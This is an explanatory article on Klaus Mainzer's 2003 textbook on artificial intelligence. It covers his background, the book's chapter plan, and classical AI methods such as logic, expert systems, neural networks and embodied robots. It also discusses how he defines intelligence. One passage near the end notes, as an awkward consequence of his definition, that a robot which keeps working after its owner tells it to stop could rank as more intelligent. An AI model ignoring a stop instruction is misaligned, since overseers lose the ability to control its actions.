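# Klaus Mainzer's 2003 textbook "KI – Künstliche Intelligenz: Grundlagen intelligenter Systeme"

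## The book, its author and artificial intelligence in 2003

*KI – Künstliche Intelligenz: Grundlagen intelligenter Systeme* ("AI – Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Intelligent Systems") is an introduction to artificial intelligence by the German philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer, published in Darmstadt in 2003. It is broader than most computer science textbooks because Mainzer covers "intelligent systems" in nature as well as in technology, from organisms and brains to logic programs, robots and computer networks. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he later taught, keeps an annotated list of his publications, *Books*. Its entry for a 2016 book describes intelligent systems as able to solve problems efficiently and more or less on their own.

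The book appeared under two imprints. The library catalogue IxTheo lists *KI* (2003) as a volume of 296 pages with diagrams from the Wissenschaftliche Buchgesellschaft (WBG, roughly "Scientific Book Society") in Darmstadt. Augsburg University, Mainzer's employer at the time, lists it under the Primus-Verlag, also in Darmstadt, with the same title, year and page count but a different ISBN. Primus belonged to the WBG, according to BookBrainz's *WBG (Wissenschaftliche Buchgesellschaft)*, so the two are almost certainly the same text. The WBG sends books to its members by mail order, and the Primus imprint was probably for ordinary bookshops.

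No full text is freely available online, so this account of the contents relies on the short summary in the TUM list, library records and later references to the book, including Mainzer's own. No reviews have surfaced. The little evidence of its reception suggests modest success as a study book. The TUM list links to a newspaper review of Mainzer's *Leben als Maschine?* (2010), a book on systems biology and robotics, but to no review of the 2003 introduction. BayFOR's *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer*, a curriculum vitae from a Bavarian research agency, records translations and new editions for many of his books but none for this one. An author's own lists are weak evidence of a book's reception, however, and these don't show how many students used it.

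### Mainzer before 2003

Mainzer, born in 1947, came to AI from mathematics. He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Münster and took his doctorate there in 1973 with a dissertation on constructive and algorithmic procedures in mathematics, which prove that an object exists by producing it step by step. TUM's biography *Klaus Mainzer* connects that dissertation to all his later work through the question of how far the world is predictable and computable. His second thesis, in 1979, dealt with space, geometry and the continuum. He became professor of the foundations and history of the exact sciences at Konstanz in 1981 and took the chair of philosophy and philosophy of science at Augsburg in 1988.

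From the early 1990s, Mainzer's main topic was complex systems. A complex system, such as a flock of birds, a market, a weather pattern or a brain, consists of many interacting parts, none of which controls their joint behaviour. The mathematics of such systems is mostly nonlinear, so effects need not be proportional to their causes, and a small disturbance can push the whole system into a new state. This background matters more to a reader of the 2003 book than the list of his posts, because someone who already describes brains, economies and ecosystems with the same equations has little reason to treat machine intelligence as a separate science.

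In Augsburg he also helped to build an institution on this idea. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Informatics opened on 27 November 1998 with Mainzer as its first managing director and members from every faculty of the university. (Some of his biographies date the directorship from 1988, along with his chair, but Academia Europaea's *Klaus Mainzer* correctly gives 1998.) Mainzer, Blum and colleagues (1999) published the opening speeches in *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik (IuK) als fachübergreifende Aufgabe*, whose title describes information technology as a task for all disciplines. In his own speech, Mainzer described computing as know-how that cuts across the other fields. He said it gave the natural sciences a kind of virtual nature inside the computer, with simulated molecules and artificial life, and gave law, economics and the humanities a virtual society in the network,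 with topics such as electronic commerce, data protection and "teledemocracy". The speech was partly a bid for regional funding, so its tone is cheerful ("Silicon Valley on the Lech"). The plan of the book five years later again groups nature and society under information processing.

### The earlier books

By 2003 Mainzer had already written about most of the book's themes. *Computer – Neue Flügel des Geistes?* ("Computers – New Wings of the Mind?", 1994) is an 882-page study of computing in technology, science, culture and philosophy. Its first two parts share the title "The Evolution of Intelligent Systems", and the phrase "intelligent systems" reappears in the subtitle of the 2003 book. The first part, on programs and machines, covers the history of calculating devices, the limits of computability, the logic of AI and systems that store expert knowledge. The second deals with complex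 systems, biological evolution and neural networks. Two further parts cover computer-aided research and the philosophy of mind, ending with a section on computer ethics.

*Gehirn, Computer, Komplexität* ("Brain, Computer, Complexity", 1997) is much shorter, at 246 pages, and centres on the brain. Mainzer presents the brain as a new model for computing, in which systems learn and organise themselves, whereas older computers only carried out a program. He also asks whether technical systems could ever have feelings and consciousness. *Computernetze und virtuelle Realität* ("Computer Networks and Virtual Reality", 1999) is about the internet and what he calls the knowledge society. He proposes that people will need autonomous, mobile software agents to find their way through so much stored knowledge.

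A companion volume appeared in the same year as the AI book. Mainzer's *Computerphilosophie zur Einführung* (2003), at 222 pages, belongs to a well-known series of short introductions from the Junius publishing house in Hamburg. It treats the logical and epistemic foundations of computing and its ethical consequences. According to the TUM list, Mainzer explains in it why limits of computability that people once assumed must fall or be relativised, with quantum computers, cellular automata and neural networks as his cases. (A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state by the same simple rule.)

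### The plan of the 2003 book

In his summary, Mainzer calls AI an interdisciplinary research field and goes through the viewpoints chapter by chapter. He starts with chapter 2; chapter 1 is presumably an introduction.

| Chapter | Subject | Earlier treatment by Mainzer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logic and computer science | 1994, part one |
| 3 | Theories of information and evolution | 1994, part two; artificial life in 1997 |
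| 4 | Brain research and cognitive science | Neural networks in 1994; the brain in 1997 |
| 5 | Robotics | No chapter of its own |
| 6 | Internet and World Wide Web | 1999 |
| 7 | Telematics and ubiquitous computing | Networks in general in 1999 |
| 8 | AI in space flight; extraterrestrial intelligence | None |

Two terms in the table are typical of the period. Telematics combines telecommunications and computing, as in a car that receives traffic data. Ubiquitous computing is the idea that computers will be built invisibly into everyday objects, so that rooms, clothes and appliances process information without anyone sitting at a screen.

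The book starts with formal reasoning, then moves on to living things and brains. Chapter 5 covers robots, and later chapters cover machines connected to each other and to their surroundings, ending with machines in space. Much of the first half condenses Mainzer's 1994 and 1997 books for beginners. The robotics chapter looks like the largest addition, and it was timely because robots were then central to a debate about what intelligence requires.

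The summary shows the book's scope, but not how long each chapter is or how technical the book is.

### Symbols, networks, agents and bodies

Readers of 2003 met AI as a field with several rival approaches, none of them clearly in the lead.

The oldest approach was symbolic AI. Its practitioners write knowledge down as symbols and rules, and a program draws logical conclusions from them. From "all mammals breathe air" and "whales are mammals", the program derives that whales breathe air, and it can display each step. Expert systems put this to commercial use. Developers question specialists, such as physicians, and store the answers as rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms, consider that disease". The program then applies the rules to new cases. The advantage of this approach is that a person can check the reasoning, but someone has to write the rules, and experts cannot put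 much of what they know into words.

Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people enter. A network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and passes on a signal of its own, and the links between units have different strengths. The examples might be images of handwritten digits with the right answers. A learning procedure adjusts the strengths until the network's output fits those answers. The resulting knowledge is spread across thousands of these strengths, which makes it hard to read off.

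In AI, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts in them towards a goal. It can use any mechanism, such as rules, a neural network or a fixed table of reactions. A cleaning robot is clearly an agent, while a thermostat is a borderline case.

Embodiment is the thesis that intelligence requires a body that senses and acts. Its supporters hold that a program without a body merely manipulates symbols that mean something to its programmers. They add that a good body reduces the computation needed, as when a springy leg adapts to rough ground without any calculation. In *Abenteuer Künstliche Intelligenz* (2002), a German travelogue through the field of artificial intelligence, the journalist Jörg Auf dem Hövel devoted a chapter to the shift from pure calculation to the autonomous robot. The chapter's motto was that every mind needs a body, and he visited the Swiss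 centre of what he called the new paradigm.

### The field in 2003

The computer scientist Bernhard Beckert included a short history of the field's booms and disappointments in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, his 2003 lecture slides for the University of Koblenz-Landau in Germany. In his account, researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" at a Dartmouth College meeting in 1956. Between 1966 and 1974 they discovered how quickly the number of possibilities outgrows any computer, and work on neural networks almost stopped. An expert systems industry boomed from 1980 to 1988 and then collapsed in the so-called "AI winter". Neural networks came back into favour from about 1985 to 1995, probabilistic methods brought more technical depth from 1988, and "agents" became the new buzzword after 1995.

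Beckert could report real but narrow achievements. Programs regularly beat chess grandmasters and produced rough translations of texts, and one had proved a statement in algebra, the Robbins problem, that had been open for 60 years. Students also had to judge which of these harder tasks a machine could manage: driving through the centre of a big city, playing decent Go, writing a deliberately funny story, and translating spoken English into spoken German in real time. Go programs of the period still lost to average amateurs. The RoboCup initiative, which uses robot football as a test problem, aimed to beat the human world champions by 2050.

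Beckert's slides list as promising applications the verification of hardware and software, the Semantic Web (a version of the web whose content machines can interpret), data mining, autonomous agents, speech and face recognition, and translation. Neural networks are not on the list, and in his history their comeback ends in 1995. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data, became the dominant method only in the 2010s. In 2003 most working networks had few layers, and both the data and the computing power for larger ones were lacking. Rolf Eraßme's philosophical dissertation from Aachen, *Der Mensch und die „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2002), has a similar balance in its survey of the technology. It first covers expert systems, intelligent assistants and intelligent agents, under the heading of knowledge-based and related systems, and then covers "connectionist"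 systems (neural networks) separately.

### Two ways to introduce AI

Beckert's course differs from Mainzer's book less in its topics than in what holds them together. Beckert starts by sorting definitions of AI along two lines, thinking or acting, and like a human or rationally. That yields four possible aims, and most computer scientists in the field, he notes, choose to build things that act rationally. To act rationally is to do what one can expect to achieve one's goals best, given the information at hand. An agent then has an exact definition as a function from percept histories to actions, in symbols

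f : P* → A,

where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A the set of possible actions. For a cleaning robot, the sequence "clean, clean, dirt" might lead to the action "vacuum". The task of AI is to find the function that performs best in a given class of environments. Since perfect rationality would take more computation than any machine has, the realistic aim is the best agent for the available hardware.

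This gives a course a clear structure, because search, logic, learning and robotics all become ways of computing f and can be compared by their results. But it leaves out everything that does not affect performance, and Beckert openly says that the approach "completely misses the perhaps most central aspect of being human", consciousness.

Mainzer's book is organized by kinds of systems and the sciences that study them, and no single formula unites its chapters. Neuroscience, which Beckert lists among the historical roots of AI, shares a chapter with cognitive science, and evolution shares one with information theory. The web and ubiquitous computing, which Beckert sees as developments that open up new applications, also get their own chapters, presumably because Mainzer regards a network of machines as a candidate for intelligence in its own right. The course is a better start for a future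 programmer because it defines what counts as success, which the book's plan does not.

The plan does suit a problem that Beckert describes in his summary, the unresolved split between "soft", human-oriented AI and "hard", rational AI. He counts bridging this gap among the challenges for research. An introduction that puts logic, brains and robots under one concept is an attempt to do this, and its success depends on whether "intelligent system" means the same thing in each chapter.

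## How the book builds up intelligent systems, from logic to robots and networks

Mainzer starts with machines that follow written rules and moves on to systems whose behaviour nobody has written down. *The Embodied Mind*, which he published two years later, covers most of the same topics in English and lists the 2003 book among its references. His later introduction to AI gives fuller examples from logic. Both works show how he explains the methods, but they don't establish which examples he used in 2003.

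### Logic

In formal logic, letters stand for statements that are either true or false, and words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if" connect them. An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. In 1965 J. A. Robinson proposed the resolution method, a mechanical way to check validity. Mainzer (2020) explains in *Artificial intelligence* that the method works by refutation. The program assumes that the conclusion is false and tries to derive a contradiction.

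Suppose the premises are "if it rains, the street gets wet" and "it rains", and the conclusion is "the street gets wet". Let A stand for "it rains" and B for "the street gets wet". "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the program starts with the two premises and the denial of the conclusion:

1. not A, or B
2. A
3. not B

Lines 1 and 3 contain B and its opposite. The program deletes this pair, leaving "not A", which contradicts line 2. The denial was therefore false, and the conclusion follows. The program only has to find matching symbols and delete them, so it doesn't need to know anything about rain or streets.

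The programming language PROLOG, in use since the early 1970s, uses this to store knowledge. A programmer might enter the fact that Socrates is the teacher of Plato, and the rule that x is a pupil of y if y is a teacher of x. A query for the pupils of Socrates then returns Plato, although nobody entered that Plato is his pupil. In another of Mainzer's examples, the query whether Socrates is Xanthippe's teacher returns "no" because the program has no information from which to derive a "yes". The answer therefore doesn't show whether the statement is false or the information is missing.

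For simple statements like these, resolution always ends, although the computing time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. In predicate logic, which has expressions such as "for all x" and "there is an x", it may never end. The usual proof that no better method exists goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and is itself a refutation. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the result is "stops", D runs for ever, and if the result is "runs for ever", D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

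Logicians can express the question whether a program stops as a formula of predicate logic. It follows that no program can decide the validity of all such formulas, let alone every mathematical question. Resolution eventually finds a refutation if the formula is valid. If it isn't, the search may never end, and a user who has waited a week cannot tell which case applies. Faster computers don't remove this limit, and Mainzer adds that human intelligence has the same limits. In the later chapter *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), he traces the practical limits of computers to the theoretical ones. The undecidability result rules out a single method for all cases, but a program can still prove any particular theorem that has a proof.

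### Expert systems

Logic supplies valid steps of reasoning but no knowledge of medicine or chemistry. The first AI researchers hoped general methods would be enough, but the General Problem Solver, a 1962 program, disappointed them. Expert systems add rules for a specialist field, and a separate part of the program selects and combines them.

Two rules for a medical system might be "if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis, examine the spinal fluid". In forward chaining, the program starts from the data. It finds fever and a stiff neck in the patient's record, applies the first rule, and uses the result to apply the second. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal. To decide whether to examine the spinal fluid, it looks for a rule with that conclusion, then for a rule that leads to suspecting meningitis, and then checks the record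 for the two symptoms. Mainzer compares the two directions with synthesis and analysis in the work of the Greek mathematician Pappus.

Mainzer's medical example shows why the direction of a rule matters. The rule is that a patient with a heart attack has heart enzymes in the blood. A physician who starts from the blood test can't infer a heart attack from this rule alone, because other damage to the heart can release the same enzymes. A diagnostic program therefore needs further rules or some way of handling uncertainty.

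The greater difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down. Mainzer distinguishes the facts in textbooks and journals from heuristic knowledge, the "art of good guessing" that experts acquire over years of practice. In his example, a learner driver starts with textbook rules, but no real traffic situation exactly matches a rule's conditions, and only practice makes a good driver. Specialists also rely on background knowledge they take for granted. A family doctor who has known a household for generations will interpret a symptom differently from a young specialist with the same medical training.

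Adding more rules doesn't solve this problem, and large collections of rules become unmanageable. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed frames, which gather everything about one kind of object in a single form. A frame for zebras has one slot for the pattern of the coat and another for the feet. Frames make the knowledge easier to survey, but a person still has to fill them in. The driving example is therefore good evidence against relying on written rules, but it is no evidence against machines that learn to drive in some other way.

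### Evolution and cellular automata

A genetic algorithm imitates evolution, which produced capable organisms without anyone writing down the solutions. The program begins with a population of random candidate solutions, usually strings of zeros and ones, and scores each one. It keeps the better candidates, recombines parts of them, flips a few digits at random and scores the new generation. After many rounds, the population usually contains much better solutions than at the start. Mainzer applies the method to document search, where each string encodes a set of documents and their key terms, and the score measures their relevance to the user.

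Unlike an expert system, a genetic algorithm can work without anyone who knows how to solve the problem, but someone must be able to measure success. If the measure is poor, the algorithm will optimise the wrong thing. It can also get stuck on a solution that is better than all its close variants but far from the best.

Cellular automata show how much structure simple rules can produce. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells with two colours have 2³ = 8 combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each rule is named after the binary number its list forms, which Mainzer compares to the DNA code of an artificial organism. Rule 90 (01011010) turns a single black cell into a regular pattern of nested triangles. Rule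 30 (00011110) is just as simple, but much of its pattern looks random.

For many such patterns there is no known shortcut, so finding the thousandth row means working through the rows before it. Mainzer concludes that complex systems in nature "are computational, but they are not necessarily computable". This wording is misleading, because any computer can produce the thousandth row of rule 30, which makes it computable in the mathematical sense, though not quickly. Some cellular automata, however, can imitate any computer, and for these it is undecidable whether a given pattern will ever appear, meaning that no program can determine the answer in every case.

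### Neurons that learn

Evolution improves a population over generations, but an organism's genes stay largely the same throughout its life. A brain lets an individual learn. Chapter 4 therefore adds systems, absent from chapter 3, that change their own behaviour while in use.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a nerve cell. According to Heidelberg University's lecture slides on neural networks, all inputs counted equally in this model and its threshold was fixed. Frank Rosenblatt later gave each input its own weight and added a procedure that adjusts the weights using examples.

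Take a neuron with two inputs, the weights 0.2 and 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise. With the inputs (1, 0) the sum is 0.2, so the output is 0. If the right answer is 1, the neuron corrects each weight by the formula

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (wanted output − actual output) × input.

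With a learning rate of 0.4, the first weight becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.6. The second stays at 0.4 because its input was 0 and did not contribute to the error. The same inputs now have a weighted sum of 0.6, and the neuron outputs 1.

This works for many tasks but fails for "either but not both", where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1. The inputs (0, 1) should also give 1, but their sum is only 0.4, so the formula raises the second weight to 0.8. The inputs (1, 1) should give 0, but their sum is 1.4, so the formula lowers both weights by 0.4. This returns them to their starting values of 0.2 and 0.4, and the cycle repeats forever.

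Other weights or another threshold wouldn't help. The inputs (0, 0) should give 0, so the threshold has to be above zero. Each input alone should produce a 1, so each weight has to reach the threshold. But then the two weights together are at least twice the threshold, and the neuron also fires when both inputs are 1. Geometrically, a single neuron divides the possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to this limit in 1969.

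A hidden layer, a set of neurons between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. In one such network, both hidden neurons weight each input by 1. The first has a threshold of 0.5 and fires when at least one input is 1, while the second has a threshold of 1.5 and fires only when both are. The output neuron weights the first by 1 and the second by −1, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | "At least one" | "Both" | Output |
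|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, a person chose the weights. Rosenblatt's procedure cannot find them, because the examples it learns from contain the right answer for the output neuron but not for the hidden ones. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each hidden weight contributed to it. For this, the sharp threshold must be replaced with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight causes a small change in the output.

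Mainzer's example is NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud by comparing its attempts with the correct pronunciation. It stores no pronunciation rules, and its weights hold the kind of unwritten knowledge that expert systems lack. But NETtalk depends on people for its examples and has no contact with anything the words describe.

### Robots that learn through their bodies

Chapter 5 places the learning system in the physical world. A stationary industrial robot repeats programmed steps, which works as long as every part is where the program requires it. A classical mobile robot has a symbolic description of its surroundings, which the program has to update whenever the robot moves. In Mainzer's example, a robot moves around a table with a ball and a cup on it. It stores the statement that the cup is behind the ball, but this is false from the other side of the table.

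A learning robot can do without such a description. Mainzer describes a small wheeled robot with proximity and collision sensors. When it hits an obstacle, both kinds of sensor are active at once. Its neural network follows a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. After enough collisions, the signal from the proximity sensors alone makes the robot turn away before it hits anything. Its designers chose the sensors and the learning rule but gave it no map or definition of "obstacle".

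A walking machine from the University of Illinois goes down a gentle slope with a human-like gait, driven only by gravity, inertia and the impact of its feet. It has no central controller, which is evidence that a good body reduces the computation needed for walking. But the machine can't do anything else, so it is hardly an example of intelligence. A six-legged robot from Munich is closer to Mainzer's purpose. Each leg has separate modules for lifting, swinging and coordinating the two movements, and the robot learns to walk on unknown ground.

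In the Max Planck Society's *Robots start learning*, the robotics researcher Ralf Der takes a similar view. He compares the two approaches to ways of bringing up children. Adults can tell a child exactly what to do, or they can observe what the child does best and encourage it. Der favours the second approach for robots.

Mainzer argues that categories and abstract thinking also grow out of bodily experience, as when infants form concepts by grasping and tasting things. His robotic evidence is a machine that learns to sort objects by their texture and electrical conductivity, which is far from abstract thought. He cites NETtalk for "high level" abilities, but it has no body that explores the world. In practice, a robot that develops its own behaviour may develop the wrong behaviour, so Mainzer (2009), in *From embodied mind to embodied robotics*, adds that self-organisation in technical systems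 needs self-control.

### Networks, agents and everyday objects

Chapters 6 and 7 move from single machines to connected ones. On the internet, data travel in packets that carry the address of their destination. Each router, a computer at a junction of the network, has a table of scores for its neighbours and forwards a packet to the neighbour with the best-scoring route. No central office plans the journey. When routers store packets and send them again, they can together cause congestion that no single router can resolve.

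Mainzer again proposes software agents to help users cope with the amount of information. These agents sort e-mail, prepare purchases or fight off viruses. A stationary agent stays on one server, while a mobile agent travels through the network as code and keeps working when its owner is offline. Agents can exchange messages in KQML, a language modeled on philosophical theories of speech acts, which marks the purpose of each message.

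In 2005 Mainzer also expected that people would breed agents with the genetic algorithms described earlier, using users' preferences as the measure of fitness. Each agent would start with a user's profile and gain or lose "energy" depending on how well its searches went. The successful agents would reproduce with small mutations.

Ubiquitous computing extends the network to everyday objects. Mainzer describes "tabs", "pads" and "boards", which are computers the size of a sticky note, a sheet of paper and a blackboard, as well as chips in alarm clocks and microwave ovens. He prefers these to virtual reality because people have bodies and like to handle familiar things, so computing should be built into those things instead of requiring people to enter the computer. He wants the technology to be calm and invisible. A drawback is that it is difficult to check or correct a device that one doesn't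 notice.

Mainzer counts such networks as intelligent systems because his criterion, independent and efficient problem-solving, doesn't require a single body or brain. Ants organise transport through chemical signals without a supervisor, and the colony solves problems that no single ant could. Mainzer (2016), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, draws the same parallel between animal swarms and technical infrastructure. The argument is sound for a limited task such as delivering packets, but he is less convincing when he insists that the internet as a "superbrain" is more than a metaphor. The learning he cites takes place in search programs that run on the network, and a resemblance between data traffic and brain activity doesn't show that the two have the same function.

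Chapter 8 covers space flight, which also needs machines that can act independently. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a robot there cannot wait for instructions at every step.

### Order without a central controller

Self-organisation, in which local interactions produce order in a complex system, connects the sequence. Mainzer notes that cellular automata, neural networks, insect colonies and walking animals all lack a central processor. In *Computer Technology and Evolution*, Mainzer (1998) had already argued that self-organisation is important because computation is simple only for linear problems. Most problems in nature and society are nonlinear, so a central planner cannot work everything out in advance. His article *The emergence of mind and brain* applies this argument to evolution, since genes cannot prepare an organism for every future situation and it has to organise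 part of its behaviour as it goes along.

Logic fits this idea least well. A resolution program follows one procedure, and an expert system applies rules from a common store, so chapter 2 serves more as a contrast and an account of the limits on computation. Even the later systems are less decentralised than they look. A genetic algorithm needs a common measure of fitness, and a network like NETtalk needs correct answers from outside and an error signal that passes back through all its layers. Both run without a central controller, but people still set the goal. Self-organisation alone doesn't guarantee a useful result, since local interactions produce internet congestion as well as ant trails.

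## What Mainzer counts as intelligent, and what he says of machine minds and ethics

Mainzer needs a broad definition of intelligence to cover systems as different as theorem provers, ant colonies, robots and data networks. In his 2016 book *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he calls a system intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. The degree of its intelligence depends on how independent it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient its method is.

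On the previous page, he cites the 2003 textbook for the plan to define intelligence by measurable properties, without reference to human beings, so the idea probably goes back to that book. But the 2003 wording has not turned up in any accessible source, and Mainzer may have added the three scales later. Some of his examples must be newer, such as smartphones and the self-organising factories of "Industrie 4.0", a slogan from 2011.

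### What the definition measures

Mainzer wants to grade systems without first settling what intelligence is. He takes his model from Einstein, who said that time is what a clock measures. A physicist can time a falling stone without settling what time is.

Computer scientists can measure efficiency quite exactly. A program that looks for a name in an alphabetical list of a million entries may need a million comparisons if it starts at the top. If it checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats this, it needs at most 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a problem in a similar way, by how fast the work grows with the size of the input when the best method is used. Mainzer's example of independence is the self-driving car, which engineers grade by how much of the driving it does without a person.

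These measures cover only a limited range of tasks. Nobody has a formula for the complexity of running a household or calming a frightened patient. Efficiency also depends on which resource one counts, and a machine may do better than a brain on time but worse on energy. Mainzer notes that machines overtook people long ago in processing speed, but that brains work far more efficiently than supercomputers, which use a lot of power.

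### Turing's test and the human yardstick

Mainzer rejects the older definition of AI as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action. He objects that nobody has defined "intelligent human thought", and that evolution has produced many organisms with different degrees of intelligence. Stick insects, wolves and people all solve their problems differently. Engineers often do better when they ignore the natural model. They succeeded at flight once they understood aerodynamics, and they went on to build jet aircraft, which evolution never produced.

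The best-known test that measures machines against humans is the one Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The computer scientist Jana Koehler (2021), in *Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, quotes the original version, a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator tries to find out which of the other two is the man, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with the question of what will happen when a machine takes the man's part. In the version most people know, a judge has to tell a machine from a human being.

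Turing saw it as an advantage that his imitation game separates intellectual from physical abilities, but for a supporter of embodiment this is a defect. In *The Embodied Mind*, Mainzer calls the test a restriction that newer AI should leave behind, and he wants researchers to build self-organising systems of every kind and degree. An ant colony or a walking robot would fail Turing's test at once because it cannot hold a conversation. To pass, a machine that multiplies huge numbers instantly would have to hide this ability.

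Turing didn't offer the test as a definition of intelligence, though this objection would be a good one if he had. He allowed that machines might think in a way very different from ours and still fail. He held only that this worry wouldn't matter if a machine played the game well. Mainzer wasn't unusual in rejecting the test. Koehler reports that the Loebner competition first staged it in 1991, and that persistent criticism from researchers then made it insignificant.

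### Two rival definitions

The standard alternative is the rational agent of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. As in Beckert's course, this agent responds to what it perceives with the best action available. Like Mainzer, Russell and Norvig don't require the agent to resemble a human being. But they treat the best action as an ideal, so an engineer can ask how far a given program falls short of it. Mainzer only describes systems as more or less intelligent, though he can call a power grid or a theorem prover intelligent without first working out what it perceives.

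Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers whom Koehler cites for a list of more than 70 definitions, went further in 2007 and proposed a single number. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, in symbols

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives it rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum runs over all computable environments. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

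Legg and Hutter thus fix the weights that Mainzer leaves open, and they reward breadth. A program that can only play chess scores very low on their measure, whereas Mainzer can call it highly intelligent with respect to chess. But no program can calculate K for every environment, so in practice one can only approximate their score. They also ignore effort, so an agent that computes for a century before each move scores as well as one that answers at once. Mainzer's scale of efficiency reflects this difference, which matters to anyone building the machine.

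### Two robots

Experts could rate two robots on Mainzer's three scales, from 0 to 1. One is a rescue robot that searches a collapsed building and asks its operator for help several times. The other is a cleaning robot that vacuums an empty room without help.

| | Independence | Complexity | Efficiency | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
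| Cleaning robot | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Averaging the ratings ranks the cleaning robot as more intelligent, while multiplying them ranks the rescue robot higher. Mainzer gives no reason to prefer either rule. Under his definition, one system is clearly more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one.

The rating for independence also depends on what one counts as part of the system. If the operator is included, the rescue robot and operator together work without outside help and get a 1.0. This matters for the networks in the later chapters, because a power grid "controls itself" only if one ignores its engineers or counts them as part of the grid.

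Mainzer's definition can still serve as a working definition despite these problems. His scales can describe a system without being added up, just as a doctor records pulse, temperature and blood pressure separately. But then he shouldn't speak of *the* degree of its intelligence, as if there were only one.

### Who sets the goal?

Mainzer grades a self-driving car by its ability to reach a destination that someone else has chosen. The passenger's reason for going there doesn't affect the grade, even if it is to commit a burglary. By the same standard, a computer virus that spreads quickly and without help may be just as intelligent as the software agent that fights it.

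According to Koehler, many AI researchers consider it decisive that a system can achieve goals it has set itself, though whether machines can or should do so has long been disputed. Mainzer addresses a related objection, that people ultimately set all technical systems in motion. He replies that evolution likewise gave people their abilities and limits. This is a fair answer about where intelligence comes from, but it leaves open who should decide what a machine does now.

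Mainzer leaves that question to ethics. In the same chapter he asks what people should develop AI for, and he judges it ethically by how well it serves society. Separating intelligence from ethics is reasonable, because an intelligent person can still do wrong. But since he grades more independent systems as more intelligent, a robot that carries on with its task after its owner tells it to stop could, awkwardly, count as more intelligent than one that obeys.

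### Can a machine be conscious?

Consciousness doesn't appear in the definition, but it interested Mainzer throughout this period. He had already raised the question of machine consciousness in his 1997 book on the brain, and in his summary of *Computerphilosophie zur Einführung* in the TUM list he promises a new understanding of human consciousness. He doesn't give an answer in his summary of either book.

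In *Was sind komplexe Systeme?*, Mainzer (2004) compares the brain to a layer of liquid heated from below. At a critical temperature difference, the liquid begins to turn in regular rolls. No single molecule contains this pattern, which arises from the interaction of all of them. He suggests that thoughts, feelings and consciousness could likewise be states of the whole brain that arise from the nonlinear interaction of its neurons. Researchers would then look for the equations whose solutions correspond to such states.

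Mainzer presents this as a research programme and admits that researchers have worked out only simple cases, such as the brain activity of patients with epilepsy. A model of epilepsy can describe how the brain's electrical pattern changes during a seizure, but it cannot explain why being in any brain state feels like something, and better equations may not explain it either.

If consciousness is a pattern of interactions, there is no obvious reason why only living brains should have it. Mainzer addresses this most directly in *The Embodied Mind*, where he describes software agents with simulated fear, anger and joy. These may help the agents decide quickly when information is incomplete, as emotions help people. He writes that these models are "only behavioral", but that engineers could in principle build them into "neurochemical brains and bodies" that produce feelings. He doesn't explain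 how anyone could tell that they had succeeded.

Mainzer defends the need for a body with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a brain floats in a vat of nutrients and a computer supplies all its sensory inputs. He argues that such a brain cannot work out that it is in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" refer only to things in the simulation. He concludes that even self-awareness requires a body, and he reverses Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" into "Sum, ergo cogito". His conclusion doesn't follow, because the example concerns what the brain's words refer to, and a brain could be mistaken about its surroundings and still have experiences.

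By 2016 Mainzer emphasizes how little intelligence depends on consciousness. He writes that technology has overtaken some human abilities, such as processing speed and storage capacity, without anything like human consciousness. These are easy cases, but they fit his 2005 view that machines don't need feelings to count as intelligent, though they might one day have them.

### The case against the computer model of the mind

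In July 2003 the WBG, which also published Mainzer's introduction, brought out a collection of essays on the opposite side, *Ist der Geist berechenbar?* ("Is the Mind Computable?"). The philosophers Wolfgang R. Köhler and Hans-Dieter Mutschler edited it. The contributors mostly attack the idea that the mind relates to the brain as software does to hardware. *Gute Bücher* (2005), a review in Frankfurt University's research magazine, Forschung Frankfurt, summarises most of their arguments.

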